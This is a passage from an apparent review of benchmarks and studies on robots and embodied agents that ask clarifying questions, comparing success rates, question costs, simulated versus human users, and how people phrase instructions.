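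These triggers don't depend on what the agent is unsure about. A model that imitates them learns to ask for the chair's color at the start, even if every chair in the house is brown. In tests, the trained model asked an average of 1.76 questions per episode out of a maximum of five. Huang and colleagues note that this matches the training data, where one or two questions per episode were typical.

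Besides success rate and SPL, they report a measure of how much dialogue helps. If $s_i$ is the success rate with at most $i$ questions, mean success progress is

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - s_0)$$

with $n = 5$. An agent scores higher if it gains a lot from its first few questions.

| Question limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15.4% | 15.8% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
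| Questions per episode | 0 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.76 |

The gains over the no-question setting are 0.4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.8 and 4.8 points, so MSP, their mean, is 2.76. A single question hardly helps, probably because the agent uses it to ask about an attribute before it has seen any candidates.

In the last step of the table, raising the limit from four to five added 0.02 questions per episode, or about ten questions over the 500 test episodes. Success rose by 2.0 points, which is also ten episodes. It's unlikely that every extra question turned a failure into a success, so differences of two points are probably noise. The overall gain of 4.8 points is more credible but not large.

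### REAL-Bench

*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) presents REAL-Bench, a set of 241 tasks in which a robot moves objects between pieces of furniture or opens and closes them. In 65 of the tasks, the request is deliberately ambiguous, as in "Can you help me move a book?" The robot starts with a list of the furniture in each room but doesn't know which objects are there. It has 30 steps, and each question it asks uses one.

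In one example, the request is to take an "eating utensil" from the sink to a desk. Gemini 3 Flash plays the user. It has the starting layout, the intended result and the vague request, and it must guide the robot toward that result without revealing the object's exact position. It may name the object only after the robot has seen it, so a program tells it what is in the robot's view after each action. Once the robot has found wooden chopsticks and a silver fork, the simulated user can specify the chopsticks.

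This is more like a real conversation than VL-LN's shortest-path directions, because people often decide what they want when they hear what is available. It also means that the robot has to explore before it can get a full answer by asking.

The training data came from a planner with access to every object's location. A language model made some of the instructions vague and added questions and answers. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained first to imitate these episodes and then in the simulator, where it could ask the simulated user questions.

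| Model | Ambiguous requests (65 tasks) | Detailed requests with lookalike objects (56 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, imitation only | 36.9% | 30.4% |
| Trained model, with practice | 56.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3% | 30.4% |

Mi and colleagues emphasize that their model beats the leading commercial models on ambiguous requests. It completed 37 of the 65 tasks, two more than Gemini 3 Pro, and all the tasks were set in one test home. Their model was also trained with this kind of simulated user, while the others were not. The result is still impressive for a model of its size.

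All four models did better on ambiguous requests than on detailed requests involving similar-looking objects. The two sets contain different tasks, so this doesn't prove that ambiguity is easier to handle, but the failures that Mi and colleagues examined by hand are consistent with it. Of their trained model's 53 failures, 25 came from confusing one object with another and 17 from leaving out a necessary action, a category that includes failing to ask.

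### One episode from request to finish

Mi and colleagues describe in detail one complete episode from a run of the same agent on a physical robot. A person asks the robot to fetch a food item from a bread stand and put it in the microwave.

| Steps | What the robot does | Ability involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Goes to the microwave and opens the door | Planning |
| 3–4 | Goes to the bread stand and scans it | Exploration |
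| 5 | Notices that several similar items fit the request | Disambiguation |
| 6–7 | Asks which one, and gets an answer that describes it | Disambiguation |
| 8 | Matches the answer to one item in view | Disambiguation, by grounding the answer |
| 9–12 | Picks it up, returns, puts it in the microwave and finishes | Carrying out the task |

This episode requires almost no intent inference, because the request already specifies what kind of object to fetch and where to put it. A REAL-Bench request for a "timekeeping device" requires a little more. The agent correctly took this to mean a clock, went to the right desk and found several candidates. It failed only at disambiguation, picking the wrong one without asking.

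REAL-Bench still names the target in broad terms, such as "eating utensil" or "timekeeping device", so it doesn't combine questions with a request as indirect as "The room feels stuffy" either.

### What a question costs

| Benchmark | Limit | Effect on training | Effect on the reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN-Bench | Four rounds, for AIUTA | None, because AIUTA needs no training | A separate count, in successful episodes only |
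| Ask-to-Act | Usually the minimum needed, before a penalty | Useful questions earn a reward, and extra ones cost | Lowers ARS but not success |
| VL-LN | Five | The model imitates a script | Higher MSP if few questions are enough |
| REAL-Bench | Only the 30-step limit | A valid question earns 1 point, up to three times at most | None |

None of these benchmarks directly lowers the success rate when an agent asks a question, so within the limits the agent is free to ask whenever the answer might help. REAL-Bench encourages questions the most. Its training reward adds 1 point for a valid question, and subtracts 0.03 for each step and 2 for putting the object in the wrong place. This reward makes sense for training a model that hardly ever asks, but it doesn't teach the model how much a question burdens the person who has to answer it. ARS comes closest to penalizing that burden, although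 it counts every surplus question equally, whether the person is awake or asleep.

CoIN counts questions only in successful episodes, so its average leaves out the questions a person answers in failed ones. If an agent asks one question when it succeeds and four when it fails, and it succeeds in 10% of episodes, the reported average is 1, but the person answers an average of 3.7 questions per episode.

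### Better questions or just more information?

An agent that may ask questions gets information that a silent agent doesn't, so a higher score doesn't show that it asks good questions. In VL-LN, Huang and colleagues provide a useful control by also testing their dialogue model with a full description that singles out the target, both with and without answers to its questions.

| What the agent starts with | No answers | Answers |
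|---|---|---|
| Category only | 15.4% | 20.2% |
| Full description | 21.8% | 25.0% |

Giving the agent the description at the start raised success by 6.4 points, slightly more than the 4.8 points gained by letting it ask questions. When the agent already had the description, answers to its questions still added 3.2 points, and that gain can't come from learning what the target looks like.

Much of the gain from dialogue probably came from directions. With full descriptions, the dialogue model ran out of steps without getting near the target in 46 episodes, compared with 84 for a model trained without dialogue. Episodes in which the agent stopped at the wrong object of the right category fell only from 143 to 124. The answer to a route question lets the agent skip some exploration but gives it little information about what the speaker meant. Benchmarks that allow route questions should report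 them separately, so that gains from directions aren't mistaken for better understanding.

Other results show that the number of questions matters less than what the agent does with them. In Ask-to-Act, the model rewarded only for subgoals asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded in 34.9% of episodes, while the model given the full reward asked 2.6 times the minimum and succeeded in 89.8%. Each answer was only a yes or a no, so detailed answers can't explain the difference. The full reward may also have taught the model to explore better, so better questions may not account for the whole gap.

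Taioli and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of AIUTA. The full system succeeded in 14.5% of trial episodes and asked 1.7 questions per success. Without the rule that skips poor matches, it succeeded in 9.9% and asked 4.6 questions per success. In the question-asking test by Zorzi and colleagues, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model asked 2.7 questions per image but got under 8% of its decisions right, so it evidently couldn't use the answers.

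None of these studies replays one agent's questions and answers to another agent. That would be a cleaner experiment, because the second agent would have the same information without having chosen the questions.

### The user who always answers

Critics can object that the simulated user in these benchmarks is always available, tells the truth and knows exactly what it wants. CoIN explicitly assumes that the user knows every detail of the target and gives true answers. Real people are sometimes out or busy. They misremember which cupboard a mug is in, and they often have no particular mug in mind.

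Four groups compared simulated answers with human ones.

| Benchmark | Who asked the questions | Success with simulated user | Success with people answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN-Bench (40 episodes) | AIUTA | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| VL-LN (100 episodes) | Dialogue model | 17% | 16% |
| VL-LN (100 episodes) | People | 91% | 93% |
| REAL-Bench (50 tasks) | Trained model | 58% | 54% |
| Question-asking test, most detailed descriptions | Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 94% |

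The close agreement is good evidence that the simulated users aren't giving nonsense. Mi and colleagues also checked 50 simulated answers by hand and judged 47 accurate and sufficient, two too vague and one wrong. But the samples are small, and with 40 episodes a true difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. A weak agent can also hide differences between users, because an agent that succeeds in one episode out of six may fail whatever answer it gets.

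The number of questions in VL-LN reveals a difference that success rates alone would have hidden. When people steered the agent, they needed 2.0 questions per episode if another person answered and 9.7 if the simulated user did. Huang and colleagues explain that the program could not answer some questions and that people tended to double-check with it. In REAL-Bench, human answers averaged 4 words and simulated answers 30. The model did slightly worse with people, mainly because some short answers still fitted more than one object.

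The simulated user can also give false answers. In VL-LN, it answers "no" to "Is this the right chair?" if the agent is looking at the right chair from 4 m away, or if the chair is near the edge of the image. An agent that relies on this answer will rule out the right chair.

The human checks do little to answer the main objection, because the people in them played the same role as the program. In CoIN's test, 20 participants received a picture of the target and answered questions about it. The experiment required them to be present, cooperative and certain of the goal. The checks show that a program can stand in for that kind of person, but not how an agent would cope with someone who answers "whichever is closest" or changes their mind on hearing what the robot has found. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that real users may introduce new goals partway through a task.

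Training with a perfect user can also teach an agent to ask too much. In the stuffy room example, where a wrong action costs 0.5 and a question costs 0.1, the agent should ask unless it is at least 93% sure of the target. That assumes the answer is always right. If the answer is right with probability $q$ and the agent simply follows it, the agent should act without asking when

$$p > q - \frac{c_q}{1 + c_w}$$

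With $q = 0.8$, the threshold falls to about 73%. An agent that is 85% sure should therefore ask a question if the user is perfect, but go straight to the fan with this user. An agent that is 50% sure should still ask, but the expected value of asking falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

Benchmark designers could test how well an agent judges when to ask, without recruiting human participants. The simulated user could be unavailable in some episodes, wrong in others, and indifferent in a third group, where any object that fits the request would count as a success. An agent that judges well would ask less as the answers became less reliable, and would stop asking once the user said that any cup would do.

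## Evidence from real people and physical robots

The simulated users in interactive benchmarks have exact goals and usually speak only when the agent asks them something. Recordings of people working together, which predate most of those benchmarks, show quite different behavior.

### Two people, one of whom knows the task

In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) introduced Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation (CVDN), a collection of 2,050 typed conversations between pairs of crowd workers in scans of 83 real houses. Both workers saw a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", which fit two to four rooms in the house. One worker, the navigator, moved through the house and could stop at any time to ask a question. The other, the oracle, saw the navigator's view and an animation of the next five steps along the shortest route.

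The average conversation had about three questions and answers. In about 5% of conversations, the navigator asked nothing and picked the right room by luck. A random guess among two to four rooms is right at least a quarter of the time, so if most navigators had tried a room first, far more than 5% of conversations would have ended without a question. Navigators evidently preferred to ask, which took them only a little time.

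In a sample of 100 conversations, nearly a quarter of the navigators' messages had no real content, such as "Ok, now where?" These messages still worked because the oracle could see where the navigator was standing. In 12.5% of the sampled conversations, someone had to clear up a misunderstanding, as when an oracle apologized for saying left instead of right.

*TEACh* (2021) moved from finding rooms to doing chores in simulated homes. A commander knew the task and could look up where objects were, while a follower did the work without knowing the task at first. Sessions averaged about 14 messages, ranging from 6 for watering a plant to 28 for making breakfast.

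Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, labeled the purpose of every message in about 3,000 of these sessions. Their counts imply that followers asked about 2.6 questions per session, divided roughly as follows:

| What the follower asked about | Example | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | "what should I do today?" | 4,000 | 51% |
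| An object's location or other details | "where is the mug?" | 2,000 | 26% |
| Other details of the task | "How many slices of tomato?" | 670 | 9% |
| Confirmation | "Should I clean the cup?" | 540 | 7% |
| Whether anything was left to do | "Is there anything else to do" | 500 | 6% |
| A choice between alternatives | "yellow or blue mug?" | 90 | 1% |

Most interactive benchmarks are built around the kind of question in the last row, which came up about once in 34 sessions. The second row may include some similar questions, but Gella and colleagues also note that people rarely needed to clear up an ambiguity. The tasks probably explain much of this. Making coffee, for example, required a clean mug with coffee in it, and any mug would do, so followers had little reason to ask which one. These counts therefore don't show how often people would ask in a home where the speaker cared which mug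 was used.

Commanders also often gave unrequested help. They described an object's location or other details about 6,900 times, more than three times as often as followers asked. A benchmark in which the user only answers questions leaves out this help, and may make asking look more necessary than it is between people.

The transcripts also contain wrong instructions. One commander sent the follower to the wrong place for a mug. Another kept changing where some tissue boxes should go because they hadn't noticed that all the boxes had to end up on the same table. Nobody had to take turns, so some answers arrived before the questions. An agent that treats every message as a true statement of the goal would do badly here.

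Even so, *TEACh* makes cooperation look smoother than it was. Only about three quarters of the sessions succeeded, and the published benchmark leaves out the rest. Some of those sessions failed for mundane reasons, such as a lost connection, but the benchmark also excludes any in which the two people never understood each other.

### What people leave out when they write an instruction

In *TEACh*, followers could ask for any information missing from the first message. Two studies from October 2026 examine the first message alone and test robot policies on similar requests.

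Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. They then broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and scored the 750 instructions on three measures:

- coverage, the share of those components that the instruction mentions in any form;
- groundedness, the share that it names directly, so that the listener doesn't need the scene to work them out;
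- decomposition, the number of separate manipulations it describes, divided by the number of events.

Suppose the task is to put a banana and an apple in a bowl, and someone writes "put the fruit in the bowl". The task has two events and six components. The instruction covers all six, so coverage is 1. "The fruit" doesn't name either object, so groundedness is 4/6, or 0.67. The instruction describes one manipulation, but the task needs two, so decomposition is 0.5.

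| | One event | Three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.21 |

For longer tasks, people mostly gave instructions that still covered the content but no longer spelled out each part. They tended to state a rule, such as sorting by color, when one summarized the task, and they listed the moves when these had nothing in common.

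Xu and Wu then measured how much this sort of compression lowers a robot's success rate. They tested π0.5 and two other policies on 120 simulated tasks, starting from an instruction that named every action, object and destination in order. π0.5 succeeded in 38.0% of episodes with the full instruction. The table shows how much its success rate fell when they changed one feature of the instruction.

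| Change to the instruction | Example | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Points to things through the scene | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
| Gives the outcome, not the action | "All yellow objects should be in the left bin" | 4.5 |
| Groups several moves under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| Describes a whole set | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
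| Leaves out objects and destinations | An action alone | 11.1 |
| Gives only the purpose | "I want the objects sorted by color" | 15.2 |

The losses from grouping and from describing a set are large relative to the success rate of the full instruction, which was only 23.5% on the same set of about 50 multi-step tasks. Describing a whole set removed nearly half of those successes. People also talk this way more often as tasks get longer.

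The loss from giving only the purpose is similar to a result from navigation. In IntentionNav, hiding the target's name lowered one model's score by 16.8 points, and more than three quarters of its failures remained when the name was restored. Here, about 80% of π0.5's failures remained when full instructions replaced the purpose. In these two very different kinds of robot task, implicit requests clearly hurt performance, but most failures had some other cause.

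Xu and Wu found one of those causes by giving the robot fully explicit instructions one step at a time instead of all at once, which raised π0-FAST's success rate from 8.2% to 19.5%. Moving the arm back to its starting position between steps added another 11.8 percentage points for π0.5. Someone watching the robot fail at the long instruction would probably think it hadn't understood, even though the shorter commands added no information.

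This study's main weakness is that it tested the robots on instructions written by a language model, not on the 750 written by people. The model used categories drawn partly from the human instructions.

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested a policy on instructions in people's own words. They showed acquaintances videos of 12 simulated tabletop tasks and asked how they would request each one from an 8-year-old, an adult and a robot. The 37 submissions, from people aged 11 to 85, yielded 363 different phrasings. The researchers left typing errors in and gave the phrasings to a version of π0 whose training had already included rephrased instructions.

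| Who wrote the instruction | Phrasings | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 12 | 36.1% |
| A model, asked to sound natural | 186 | 26.0% |
| A model, asked to be convoluted | 72 | 24.5% |
| People | 363 | 23.0% |

The robot succeeded about a third less often when requests used ordinary wording. The benchmark's own figure comes from only 12 sentences, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The robot did slightly worse with human phrasings than with model-written ones meant to be difficult, but the success rates were within three points of each other, which is somewhat reassuring for the many benchmarks that generate their requests.

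Changing the name of one object could make a policy fail. π0.5 turned on a stove every time it was told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui went looking for such cases, so they aren't typical. Still, they show that the earlier finding that changes of style do little harm doesn't carry over to policies that turn words directly into movements. That finding came mainly from agents in which a general language model reads the request.

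Putting a language model between the person and the robot is a partial fix. Watts and Cui had one rewrite each request once, following 10 to 20 rules learned from other tasks, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". This raised success on people's phrasings by 20% to 25% in relative terms, to about 28%. The robot's physical skills hadn't changed, so wording alone caused some of the original failures.

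In both studies the writers had just watched the task succeed, so they knew what the result should look like and that the robot could produce it. Someone sitting in a stuffy room may not know what the result should look like or whether the robot can produce it.

### RoboArena: evaluators who choose their own tasks

Experiments on physical robots are hard to repeat exactly because the lighting, camera angle and objects all shift between trials. Researchers usually deal with this by standardizing a few tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, choose their own tasks. For each comparison, a central server assigned an evaluator two policies without identifying them. The evaluator arranged any scene they liked, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from nearly the same starting state. They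 then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why.

The basic method for turning such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most likely. If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. If B's strength is also 1 higher than C's, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if no evaluator compared A with C.

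This works well when every comparison has the same conditions, which is not the case here. Suppose A would complete a certain task 60% of the time and B 40%. A alone succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons, and B alone in 16%, so the result says a lot about which is better. On a task so hard that the rates are 6% and 4%, one policy succeeds alone in fewer than 10% of comparisons, and the rest say almost nothing. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model to

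$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t \, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t})$$

where $t$ runs over groups of tasks, $\nu_t$ is how common each group is, and $q_{A,t}$ is the chance that A completes a task in that group. Each $q$ depends on the policy's overall strength, the group's difficulty and how well that policy suits the group. Nobody labels the groups, because the program infers them from the preferences.

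To check the rankings, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators run all seven policies on all 612 tasks, 4,284 episodes in total. The ranking from pairwise choices matched this exhaustive ranking more closely than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did, and 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favors RoboArena because the exhaustive ranking used RoboArena's own tasks, but it is still good evidence that 17 tasks are too few to rank general-purpose robot policies.

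Evaluators could choose their own instructions, and they made requests that a template would be unlikely to include. They asked robots to uncap, unplug and dust things, and to "find the creeper toy". When one evaluator told π0-FAST to do nothing, the robot still moved. π0-FAST correctly handled a misspelled instruction, treating "non-read" as "non-red". But the evaluators were mostly robotics researchers who knew roughly what the arm could do, so their requests are a poor guide to what the public would ask for.

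Because of this variety, no two comparisons isolate a single factor, as Atreya and colleagues acknowledge. One evaluator told π0-FAST to move a carrot and then fold a towel, and it never folded the towel. It may have lost track of the second half of the instruction, which would fit what Xu and Wu found with the same policy in simulation. But folding cloth is also difficult for these arms. Separating the two explanations would take another trial with only the towel instruction, which RoboArena's evaluators had no reason to run.

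The evaluators' preferences reflect several qualities. In 11% of comparisons they didn't match the progress scores, often because both robots had made equal progress and the evaluator preferred the one that moved faster or more decisively. These preferences are useful to someone choosing a robot, but a high rank doesn't mean that a policy understands instructions well.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Luo (2026) ran controlled language tests on physical robots as well as in simulation. When the instructions were swapped, the policies mostly still picked up the object that the scene suggested. This agrees with the LIBERO results and makes it unlikely that they were caused by simulation alone.

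### Robots that ask, and the people they ask

There is less evidence about physical robots that ask questions. Mi and colleagues ran their question-asking agent on a two-armed mobile robot, where it completed 78.3% of 60 episodes. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 87%. The agent's success rate on ambiguous requests in simulation was lower, at 56.9%, but the tasks differed, so this doesn't mean that real homes are easier. Completion rates also don't show whether the questions were useful, since a robot can finish a task after a pointless question or fail it after a good one. KnowNo's kitchen trials were more informative on this point because they counted correct plans and completed tasks separately.

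The larger gap concerns the people. The table lists who gave the instructions in each of the main studies, and why.

| Study | Who gave the instructions | Why they wanted the result | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomason and colleagues | Crowd workers | The study assigned it | Another person, in simulation |
| *TEACh* | Crowd workers | The study assigned it | Another person, in simulation |
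| Xu and Wu | 50 participants | They had watched a video of it | Simulated robots, given similar instructions |
| Watts and Cui | Acquaintances of the researchers | They had watched a video of it | A simulated robot |
| Atreya and colleagues | Mostly robotics researchers | They chose it as a test | A physical robot |

No one in these studies asked a physical robot for something they needed themselves. The first four show how people describe a goal they already have in mind, and the fifth shows what experts think is worth testing. The five studies offer little evidence on how often people make requests like "The room feels stuffy", or how many of those people would accept any remedy.

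The five studies also don't measure how much people mind a robot's questions. The closest figure is from CVDN, where partners rated each other's cooperativeness at 4.52 out of 5 on average. But they gave ratings only after finding the room, the researchers barred workers whose average fell below 4, and everyone was paid to take part. The ratings might not reflect how someone cooking dinner would feel about repeated questions from a robot.

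Designers set their own penalty for each question an agent asks, and that penalty largely determines when the agent should ask. A home trial could estimate the penalty by varying how often the robot asks questions and letting people turn them off. When people turned them off would show how many questions they were willing to answer to avoid a mistake.
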